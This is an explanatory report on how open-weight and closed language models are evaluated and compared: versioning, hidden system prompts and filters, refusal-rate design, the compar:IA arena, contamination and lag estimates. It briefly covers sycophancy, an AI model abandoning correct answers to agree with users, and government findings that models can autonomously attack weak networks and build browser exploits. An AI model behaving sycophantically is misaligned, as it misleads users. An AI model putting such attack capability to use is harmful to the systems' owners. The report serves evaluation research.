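The model behind a name can change or be withdrawn. An experiment is weak evidence about later use if the developer has since replaced the model. Michaelov and colleagues mention a test of recognising prime numbers on which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the work. Some names redirect to another model name. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol, so a paper that gives only the short name identifies the model reliably only if OpenAI never redirects that name.

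The language model is only one part of the system that produces a closed service's answers, which creates a credit assignment problem for an evaluator. The system may also include a hidden system prompt, a filter, web search, a record of the user's past conversations, or reasoning that the user never sees. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment by Schick and colleagues in which a model did better at arithmetic once it had a calculator. Someone who tested only the two together would have credited the model with the calculator's accuracy.

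Information restriction means that the user gets little besides text. One test of whether models understand the physical world includes the sentence opening "As a substitute for her pillow, she filled up an old sweater with". "Leaves" is an unlikely but possible ending, while "water" is impossible. A researcher with the weights can check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", but one with only text sees just the model's most likely ending, which is probably neither word.

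Asking the model which ending makes more sense would be a different test, because it also requires skill at answering questions. Michaelov and colleagues point to evidence from grammar tests that asking directly favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Closed models are often both, so adapting a test to work with them may exaggerate their lead.

Repeated sampling can recover some of the missing information. At a temperature of 1, the share of replies that begin with a word estimates that word's probability, but rare words require many more replies than common ones. If "leaves" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "water" 1 in 100,000, a researcher would need, on average, 1,000 replies to see "leaves" once and 100,000 to see "water" once. With the weights, the researcher can compute both probabilities in a single pass through the sentence.

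### What each kind of access supports

Michaelov and colleagues sort research by what it tries to establish. The table gives their verdicts, with an example of each goal.

| Goal | Example | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Some system can pass this exam | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Generating solutions that others can check | Finding a mathematical proof | Sufficient | Sufficient |
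| Evaluation | Measuring how often a model refuses | Only if the researcher can deal with versioning | Sufficient |
| Comparison | Showing that one model refuses more than another | Only with versioning and credit assignment dealt with | Sufficient |
| Behavioural interpretability | Explaining the difference from the models' outputs | Only with all three problems dealt with | Sufficient |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Finding the part of the network that causes refusals | Not sufficient | Sometimes sufficient |

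The first two goals are easy to meet because the result doesn't depend on where it came from. A correct proof is still correct if the model that found it is no longer available. For evaluation, the table lists only versioning as an obstacle, which is right if the researcher is testing the whole service. But a researcher making a claim about the language model inside the service also faces the credit assignment problem, as Michaelov and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper.

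Open weights are only sometimes enough for mechanistic work. A researcher can inspect every weight and activation and still not know which training text produced a behaviour. Finding out may require the training data or copies of the model saved during training. Comparing several training runs with different random seeds also helps, because it shows which features appear in every run.

Developers can also give selected outsiders more access than ordinary customers get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log probabilities. White-box access adds the model's full internal activity and the ability to fine-tune it. Self-hosting an open-weight model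 gives an evaluator white-box access without anyone's permission. A developer could offer much of the same access to a closed model through a special API, without handing over the weights.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to the internals of leading closed models as highly limited and at the developer's discretion. Evaluators also get little time. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have some reason to limit access, since an outsider can use log probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

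### Why two models refuse at different rates

Suppose a researcher sends 500 borderline requests, such as questions about picking locks, to a self-hosted copy of Mixtral and to a hosted closed model. Mixtral refuses 20 (4%) and the closed model refuses 60 (12%). If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 11 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

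The researcher suspects post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and decline some requests. But the two systems also differ in at least seven other ways that could affect refusals.

| Possible cause | Control | Can a user of the hosted model apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Compare sizes within a family that had the same training | Partly; the developer may sell smaller models but seldom says how large they are or how it trained them |
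| Post-training | Compare the model with its base version, from before post-training | Only if the developer offers the base version |
| System prompt | Run both models with no system prompt, then with the same one | Partly; users can write their own but can't remove a hidden one |
| Filters | Run the model without them | Usually not, though some services mark the replies they block |
| Hidden reasoning | Turn it off, or vary its length | Depends on the model |
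| Sampling settings | Use the same settings for both models | Often not for the leading models |
| Precision | Run the same weights at 16 and 4 bits | No |
| Date | Test both models on the same days and repeat later | Yes, but only until the developer changes or retires the model |

A Mixtral user can apply nearly all of these controls, although comparing sizes depends on which ones the developer has released. The controls are useful even when applied only to Mixtral. If its refusal rate stays between 3% and 5% at every temperature, sampling settings are a less likely cause of an 8-point gap with the closed model. They are still a possible cause, because the closed model may be more sensitive to them.

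#### Counting filters separately

Filters are easier to study on services that report them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Fable 5.2 runs safety classifiers, separate programs that can decline a request, and the API labels each such refusal with a category. If the closed model in the example worked this way, the researcher might find that classifiers had caused 35 of the 60 refusals. The model itself would then have written the other 25, a refusal rate of 5%, which is barely higher than Mixtral's.

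Even then, the two models might not be equally cautious, because the closed model might have refused all 35 of the other requests if the classifiers hadn't stopped them first. Its own refusal rate could be anywhere from 5% to 12%, and a user can't narrow this range without turning the classifiers off.

Customers can set the API to automatically retry declined requests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. An evaluator who turned this on and didn't check which model had replied would attribute some of the older model's answers to Fable 5.2.

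#### Reasoning and sampling

Hidden reasoning could make refusals more or less common, since a model that thinks first may notice a danger or recognise that a request is harmless. Mixtral has no hidden reasoning. Fable 5.2 always reasons, though users can adjust its effort, and Anthropic tells them to leave out temperature and two related settings. According to the OpenAI guide, the API accepts temperature and requests for log probabilities only when reasoning is off, which isn't possible with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6 Luna, a faster and cheaper model, can run with reasoning off, so it is a better subject for a controlled experiment than OpenAI's more capable models.

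Some services accept a setting but ignore it. OpenRouter, for example, states that it ignores temperature for Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher who set the temperature to zero there could publish a paper reporting a setting that was never applied.

#### Agreement with the user

The same causes complicate studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In a typical test, the model answers a factual question correctly, the user disputes the answer, and the evaluator records whether the model changes it. A system prompt that specifies a warm, supportive tone might raise the rate of changed answers without any change to the model.

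The text of a reply also does not show partial effects in this test. Suppose the user's objection cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.55. If the software always picks the most likely answer, the reply stays the same and the test records no effect. With Mixtral, the researcher could read the drop directly. With GPT-6 Astra, the best the researcher could do is repeat the question many times and count how often the answer changes, and each count would include the effect of reasoning.

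### The French government's arena

Unequal system prompts affected a large public comparison. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that the French government opened in October 2024 to collect prompts and opinions in French. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for one before the site reveals their names. By 7 February 2026, the site had collected more than 250,000 votes and offered 104 models, 29 of them closed.

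The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a strength s and chooses the strengths that best fit the votes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Termignon and colleagues at first ran the open-weight models without a system prompt, while the closed ones typically came with default instructions from their developers. The difference became obvious when they added Chocolatine, a model that needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably. They have since made their system-prompt policy more consistent, but they warn that the older data may reflect the earlier policy.

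Suppose two models are equally capable, but the closed model's instructions make its answers friendlier and better laid out, so it wins 55% of votes. The formula gives it a lead of 0.20 in strength. After 10,000 votes, the 95% confidence interval for its share would be about 54% to 56%, which seems to rule out a tie. Collecting more votes would make the ranking look more certain without removing the bias, since the new votes would be biased in the same way.

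The example is invented, but the mechanism is plausible. Termignon and colleagues list longer answers, a confident tone and emojis among the features that may win votes regardless of content. A system prompt can easily change all three. Nobody knows how much this affected the real leaderboard.

The team couldn't exclude two other differences. A closed service might pass a prompt to a different model, or add processing before or after the model runs, without telling the customer. The team tried to avoid models that use tools or search the internet but couldn't be certain it had. compar:IA also rents many open models through OpenRouter and similar services, where some providers may run them at 8-bit or lower precision without saying so. Missing instructions and low precision would tend to hurt open models, and hidden tools would tend to help closed ones, so any overall effect probably made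 the closed models look better than they were.

The votes are therefore good evidence about which services, as configured at the time, the site's visitors preferred. They are weaker evidence that one set of weights produces better French than another. They are also a limited measure of preference, because the visitors chose to take part, many came through schools and universities, and few would have entered confidential work.

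Researchers can correct part of the comparison. compar:IA publishes its conversations after removing those that seem to contain personal data, so anyone could run the same prompts through the open models, with and without a system prompt, and ask new volunteers to vote. That would measure how much the lack of a system prompt hurt the open models, but not how much the closed models gained from their defaults, which outsiders can't switch off.

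The case also weakens Michaelov and colleagues' suggestion that researchers without enough hardware can resolve the versioning problem by renting open-weight models cheaply. Renting doesn't resolve it if the provider can change the model's precision unannounced. Their other suggestion, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is stronger. This US research facility lets scientists inspect the internal states of widely used open models for free.

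### When testing a closed model makes sense

A company choosing a customer-service system should test the language model together with its filters, hidden instructions and reasoning, because it will buy them as one product. Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers could evaluate and compare closed models as complete products if versions were stable. A buyer can manage with less stability if it tests the product on its own tasks just before signing a contract and repeats the test whenever results seem to change.

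Researchers who study how AI affects people also need to study closed services, since those are what people use. If a popular assistant gives dangerous medical advice even once, that advice is harmful no matter which part of the system caused it.

High scores from closed models deserve more credit than Michaelov and colleagues sometimes give them. They say that claims about a closed model's performance should not be taken "at face value" unless the researchers have dealt with the three problems. But if a closed system solves new problems that no open model can, that proves such a system exists, and their own table says a closed model is sufficient for an existence proof. Failures are harder to interpret. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards on a public service can hide what a model can do, and that request limits may leave an evaluator with too few results. A low score might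 also come from too little reasoning effort or a poor prompt.

Dated versions partly solve the versioning problem. OpenAI sells one version of GPT-5.1 as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, so a researcher can specify exactly which version they used. OpenAI has announced that it will shut this version down on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months after the date in its name. Other teams can check the results only until then.

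The safeguards around a fixed model can also change. OpenAI says it is continuously developing the misuse classifiers that block some requests to its GPT-5.6 models, so a refusal rate could change even if the weights stayed the same. When a customer changes versions, more than the weights may change. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 handles an API field for instructions differently from earlier models, so a change in behaviour after upgrading may come from the new weights, the new handling or both.

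Log probabilities help where services return them, especially for short answers, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that gives the probability of a word the user chooses. Special access could remove most of these limits. For example, Charnock and colleagues recommend letting evaluators query a version trained without refusals and switch off the classifiers, which would settle the question of filters in the Mixtral example.

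### Errors that open weights don't prevent

A researcher who has the weights can run a controlled experiment, but many such experiments still go wrong. A badly chosen 4-bit format can lower a good model's scores, as happened to Llama 3.1 70B on a multilingual test. Chocolatine's problems on compar:IA also came from how the site ran the model. Researchers who host a model themselves have to find working settings, which a closed service usually provides.

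Researchers often leave out the details that would reveal such mistakes. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) examined 640 papers that applied language models to programming and related tasks. Of these, 572 didn't mention the hardware, 199 didn't give the exact prompt templates, and 88 didn't document settings such as temperature. About 32% had versioning problems, and only 13% had no problem in any of the study's seven categories.

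The versioning figure rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, which Siddiq and colleagues attribute partly to the growing use of closed APIs. Their data can't establish this, because the category also includes datasets and ordinary software packages without a version number, and the later papers came from three leading conferences while the earlier ones came from a wider mix. The study checked whether papers and their files contained the necessary information, but did not rerun the experiments. The findings are better evidence of poor reporting than of a difference between open and closed models.

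### Test questions in the training data

A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions. Researchers call this contamination. If a model would get a share a of the questions right by its own ability, and has memorised the answers to a share c of them, its expected score is

a + c(1 − a)

A model with a true ability of 60% that has memorised a fifth of the answers would score 68%. Two equally good models could differ by 8 points because only one had memorised those answers. This contamination affects both open and closed models, since both are trained on large amounts of web text, and many tests are public on the web. A researcher needs the training data to search it for test questions. Those data are available for fully open models such as Pythia and OLMo, but not for most open-weight releases.

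Hosted models add a second route for test questions to reach training data, because the researcher has to send the questions to the company. Michaelov and colleagues warn that developers may train later models on user data that includes test items. Even if a company's terms forbid this, an evaluator who wants to keep a test secret has to trust the company with the questions. Anthropic, for example, requires customers of Fable 5.2 to accept 30-day data retention unless it expressly authorises an exception, though retaining data is different from training on it. Renting an open-weight model from a provider carries a similar risk, while self-hosting avoids it.

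Downloaded weights can't have been trained on a test written after their release. Mixtral's original weights date from December 2023, so a researcher who writes new questions today and runs them offline can be sure that the model wasn't trained on them. A dated version of a closed model gives some of the same assurance if the developer leaves it unchanged and the service has no web search, which could find answers to questions already online.

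With the weights, a researcher can roughly check whether a model has memorised an older test by comparing the probability it gives to a question's exact wording with the probability it gives to a reworded version. A much higher probability for the original suggests memorisation, though the original may simply be more natural. A researcher can also reword the questions and see whether the score drops. This works on closed models too, but each attempt sends the developer another version of the test.

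### What a comparison should report

Michaelov and colleagues propose a checklist for papers that use language models, and Siddiq and colleagues recommend many of the same details. A comparison between a hosted model and an open one should report at least:

- whether its claims concern the language model or the whole service;
- the exact version, provider and test dates, and for downloaded weights the source and download date;
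- all prompts, including system prompts, and whether the provider may have added its own;
- reasoning effort and sampling settings, including any that the service ignored or refused;
- precision, quantization method, software versions and hardware for self-hosted models, and which of these are unknown for hosted ones;
- tools, web search, filters and fallback models, with refusals by filters counted separately;
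- the scoring method, the number of runs and some sample replies;
- when the test questions became public and which companies have received them;
- results from at least one open-weight model, which others can still run after the closed one has gone.

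## Benchmark comparisons of open and closed models

Most public comparisons of open and closed models measure the difference in scores without trying to explain it. They usually report it as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates published in 2026 mostly fall between three and eight months. Some of that spread reflects real differences between tasks, and some comes from the choice of models, tests and counting rules. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone range from about two months to more than eight.

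### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Different models also have scores on different benchmarks, so comparing their plain average scores would be misleading.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

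expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply it separates models near its own difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose model A has scores on tests 1 and 2, and model B has scores on tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 show how A and B compare, and that comparison shows how hard tests 1 and 3 are relative to each other, even though no model has scores on both.

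A benchmark's slope determines how large the gap between two models looks. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML, which tests machine-learning skills, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. By the formula, one model 4 points above that difficulty and another 4 points below it would score 58% and 42% on WeirdML, but 70% and 30% on ARC-AGI. The gap between them would be 16 percentage points on WeirdML and 40 on ARC-AGI.

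The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives a range of plausible scores for each model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which developed the approach behind the index, places all models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale. A single number can't show that a model is excellent at coding but poor at finding facts in long documents. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. The index also requires scores between 0 and 1, which excludes tests that rank models by people's votes, including the front-end coding test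 that produced one of the open models' best results.

### Points and months

Besides the lag, a comparison can give the gap in points between the best closed and best open model on the same day. One measure can grow while the other shrinks. The table shows both for two Kimi models, using scores that Epoch AI had calculated by early August 2026.

| Open-weight model | Score | Best closed model at the time | Gap | First closed model to pass the open model's score | Lag |
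|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 4.2 points | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 7.6 points | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |

In less than six months, the gap in points between open and closed models nearly doubled, while the lag in months fell by a quarter. Closed models had begun improving faster, so each month of lag meant a larger gap in points. The gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the rate at which the best closed models' scores rose, which was about 0.6 points a month over the period covered by the first lag and 1.5 over the second.

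The gap in benchmark points between open and closed models matters to a buyer choosing a model today, but a security team needs the lag in months to estimate how soon attackers will be able to download today's best closed capabilities.

The lag between open and closed models also grows every day until a better open model comes out. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model hadn't changed. Reports often don't make clear whether they give the lag at release or on a later date.

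### The main estimates

Epoch AI has twice estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones in general capability, and its *Open-weight models* page lists its work on the lag in particular skills. The figures for its latest cyber estimate come from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Two government bodies have made their own estimates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied computer security in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro.

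| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average since January 2023 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
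| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task that agents can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Epoch rounded its first estimate down to three months in the headline. The gap averaged 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14, and varied a lot over time. Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a few weeks in 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

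The May estimate depends on what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of them. The average lag was four months by this test, and six when Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

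The average gap over the same period was 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11. By Epoch's figures, the closed frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points takes nearly seven months, so the six-month figure fits the gap in points better. "Four months" means that a closed model from four months earlier might be no better than the open model, and many people who quote the number probably take it to mean more.

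#### Lags in task length, and trends

Mozilla's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones uses data from METR, a research group that measures AI agents' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Mozilla found that closed models' horizons were 1.74 times as long as open models' and doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, the ratio corresponds to a lag of 4.4 months, since 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74.

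Open models' horizons doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and forecasts of this kind have already failed. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend line for one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Raschka puts the lag on that date at 93 days. Dborin had doubted the forecast because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement in the index came from coding.

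*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and claims that open models took half as long to catch up in each new one. In the second era, they took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the third, they took 4.8 months if the starting point is Claude Opus 4.5, but six months, well over half of 8.5, if it is GPT-5.2, which scored higher on the paper's own tests. Because there are only three eras, each with different benchmarks, the halving is worth watching but is a weak basis for a forecast.

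#### Where things stood in early December

Raschka's comparison of 3 December used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, level with Claude Fable 5.1, and Amazon Ergo scored 323, a score Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. By this measure, the best US open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November, five points above the previous best. On 1 September, Mozilla had counted a gap of only five points between closed and open models. Fable 5.1 scores 166 on Epoch's index, so if K3.1 Pro also matches it there, the gap is now about eight points. That would be about the same as in the spring, though the time lag would be shorter.

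### The US government's evaluations

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Its evaluations are broader than most. In November 2025, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning. CAISI concluded that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at release but was behind the leading US models.

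CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had yet assessed. Epoch's estimate of four months, published that May, seems to contradict CAISI's estimate of eight. The next table compares estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index figure comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), and the ECI figure comes from the same scores and method as the Kimi table above.

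| Measure | Comparable closed model | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's aggregate measure | Not a single model | About 8 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5 | 8.5 months |

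Epoch's own scores thus agree closely with CAISI's. The four-month average was lower because Epoch used the best open model available each day and resolved uncertainty in its favor. When V4 Pro came out, the best open model was Kimi K2.6, which had appeared four days earlier and scored less than two points higher. That difference was enough for K2.6 to pass GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, so its lag was five months instead of 8.5. The likely error in each score is as large as the difference between them, so a lag can change by months because of a difference in capability too small to detect reliably.

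CAISI's cost comparison found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most benchmarks, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). The comparison predates DeepSeek's August price increase. GPT-5.4 mini was a sensible model to compare with V4 Pro, because Epoch gives the two almost identical scores.

#### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities and found that it performed significantly below the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights, so the institutes can't have tested the public download, and the test is worth repeating on that version.

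One part of the test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. TechInformed reports that, on average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. Later steps take more work and knowledge, so K3 had done less than half of the job. The institutes still judged K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it a way into the network.

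Some online critics objected that cached input counted towards the token limit, because an agent that rereads its own history uses up its allowance quickly. Defenders of the test replied that more tokens help every model, so the comparison was still fair. Other critics accepted the result but doubted that it mattered for government policy, because on the current trend open models would reach the same level within about six months.

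### Why the gap depends on the task

Mozilla sorts tasks by whether open models match closed ones, the result is disputed, or closed models lead. The table gives some of Mozilla's figures, all for Kimi K3 except the last row, which is for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Task | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding (developers' blind votes) | First place at launch | Behind |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a computer terminal) | 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 |
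| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | Claude Fable 5, 86.6 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional knowledge work) | 92 rating points behind | Claude Fable 5 |
| Finding several facts in a million tokens of text | 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89% |

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) also reports K3's front-end win over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Voters judged websites and user interfaces, so the result is good evidence about that work but weak evidence about whether the code will be easy to maintain. On GDPval-AA, Fable 5 has a clear advantage over K3, since a 92-point lead means it would win about 63% of comparisons under the usual rating formula. The long-text result is the most lopsided, but it compares only two models and may have more to do with how DeepSeek built V4 Pro than with open weights in general.

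Developers can make fast progress on coding because software can check the answers automatically, which gives them an almost unlimited supply of training exercises. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can also build exercises closely resembling a public benchmark. Consultants' reports and experiment plans are harder to grade. When Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the best closed models did well on the clearly defined ones, such as coding and data analysis. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even on those.

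AISI's two kinds of cyber test suggest that open models may fall further behind closed ones on longer tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks but nearly seven months behind on a network attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long plan, and treats this result as weaker evidence than the short-task result because it has fewer tests of this kind. If open models do fall further behind on longer tasks, benchmarks made of short questions will underestimate the gap for people who want to run agents.

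Some specialised estimates are also less certain. The furniture test used 60 photos from three builds, and some models' cyber scores on Epoch's index come from only a few tests, so the difference between a seven-month lag in furniture assembly and a six-month lag in cyber skills is probably not meaningful.

### From "four months behind" to "good enough"

Closed models were already doing valuable work four months ago, but whether an open model four months behind is good enough depends on the difficulty of the buyer's task. The table applies Epoch's formula to a closed model scoring 174 and an open model scoring 166, on hypothetical benchmarks with the same slope as ARC-AGI.

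| Difficulty of the benchmark | Closed model (174) | Open model (166) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 155 | 98% | 91% |
| 170 | 70% | 30% |
| 185 | 9% | 2% |

On the easiest benchmark, the closed model would not be worth paying extra for. At a difficulty of 155, both models do well, but the open one fails five times as often. At 170 the closed model is far more useful, and at 185 neither is very useful. Real tasks have no difficulty score, so buyers have to test both models on their own tasks.

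Two of Epoch's experiments show that the lag alone is a poor guide to whether a model can do a given task. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, though six to seven months behind in cyber skills, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using published fixes that hadn't reached users yet. On Epoch's 11 office tasks, no model, including the leading closed ones, reliably met the group's standards.

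Mozilla's advice on task length has a similar weakness. Mozilla says that both open and closed models can do tasks under eight hours and that neither can do tasks over twelve. Those limits come from time horizons, the task lengths at which a model fails half the time, and few employers would consider a model that fails that often able to do the job.

#### Scores that flatter one side

Several problems make the published gap smaller or larger than the real one.

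Closed developers have models they haven't released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and they estimate a delay of at most 114 days for Fable 5. Adding 114 days would nearly double a four-month lag. But open developers also need time between training and release, so only the difference between the two delays should be added. This adjustment matters for estimating how far ahead the closed laboratories are, but it hardly matters to a buyer, who can't use an unreleased model.

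Developers also choose which of their own scores to publish. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, Epoch's cyber index put GLM-5.3 at 160, just below GPT-5.5 from April and well below the best closed models at 171. Both results could be right, since CyberGym is only one test. To limit the bias from developers choosing which scores to publish, Epoch runs some tests itself and collects others from independent leaderboards. It warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. If so, the real gap is larger than its index suggests.

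Training on a closed model's outputs, called distillation, could have a similar effect, by teaching an open model to imitate good answers to common questions without the same ability on unusual ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for K3's weak cyber results. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. The claim is more plausible for GPT-5.5, because Opus 4.8 came out 19 days before GLM-5.2, which left little time to collect its answers and train on them. Distillation would also explain why open models can follow closed ones closely without overtaking them, since they would need a better model to copy.

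The amount of reasoning a test allows can matter more than the choice of model. The Decoder describes a study in which GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on cyber tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the token limit was raised from two million to ten million. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, more than any lag in the tables above. Giving one model a higher limit could easily reverse a ranking. AISI gave every model the same limits and found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models when it raised the limit for short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million.

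Some scores for closed models also reflect more than one model. Mozilla notes that the index it used scored Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with their fallbacks, so another model may have answered some questions that a safety filter blocked. If the fallback is weaker, the score understates what the main model can do.

A higher benchmark score may not make a model more useful. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own set of benchmarks, but their company prefers Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it.

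### Cost per completed task

AISI's figures show that a model's price per token can be a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. At list prices, 100 million tokens of its network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For each pair of models, AISI then compared the average cost of the short tasks that both solved every time.

| Pair of models | Closed model | Open model | Closed ÷ open, per task | Closed ÷ open, per token |
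|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 | 71 |

GLM-5.2's advantage was larger per task than per token, and V4 Pro's was smaller. Price lists alone would have misjudged both, in opposite directions.

These figures cover only tasks that both models always solved. On harder work, a buyer also pays for failures. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs k, and the model succeeds with probability p, then the average cost of a correct result is

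(a + k) / p

provided the buyer can recognise a failure and try again. Suppose an open model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, while a closed one costs $3 and succeeds 90% of the time. With free automatic checks, a correct result costs $2.50 from the open model and $3.33 from the closed one. If a person has to spend $2 worth of time checking each attempt, the open model costs $7.50 and the closed one $5.56. The formula also assumes that repeated attempts are independent, which favours the weaker model, because some tasks will defeat it however often it tries.

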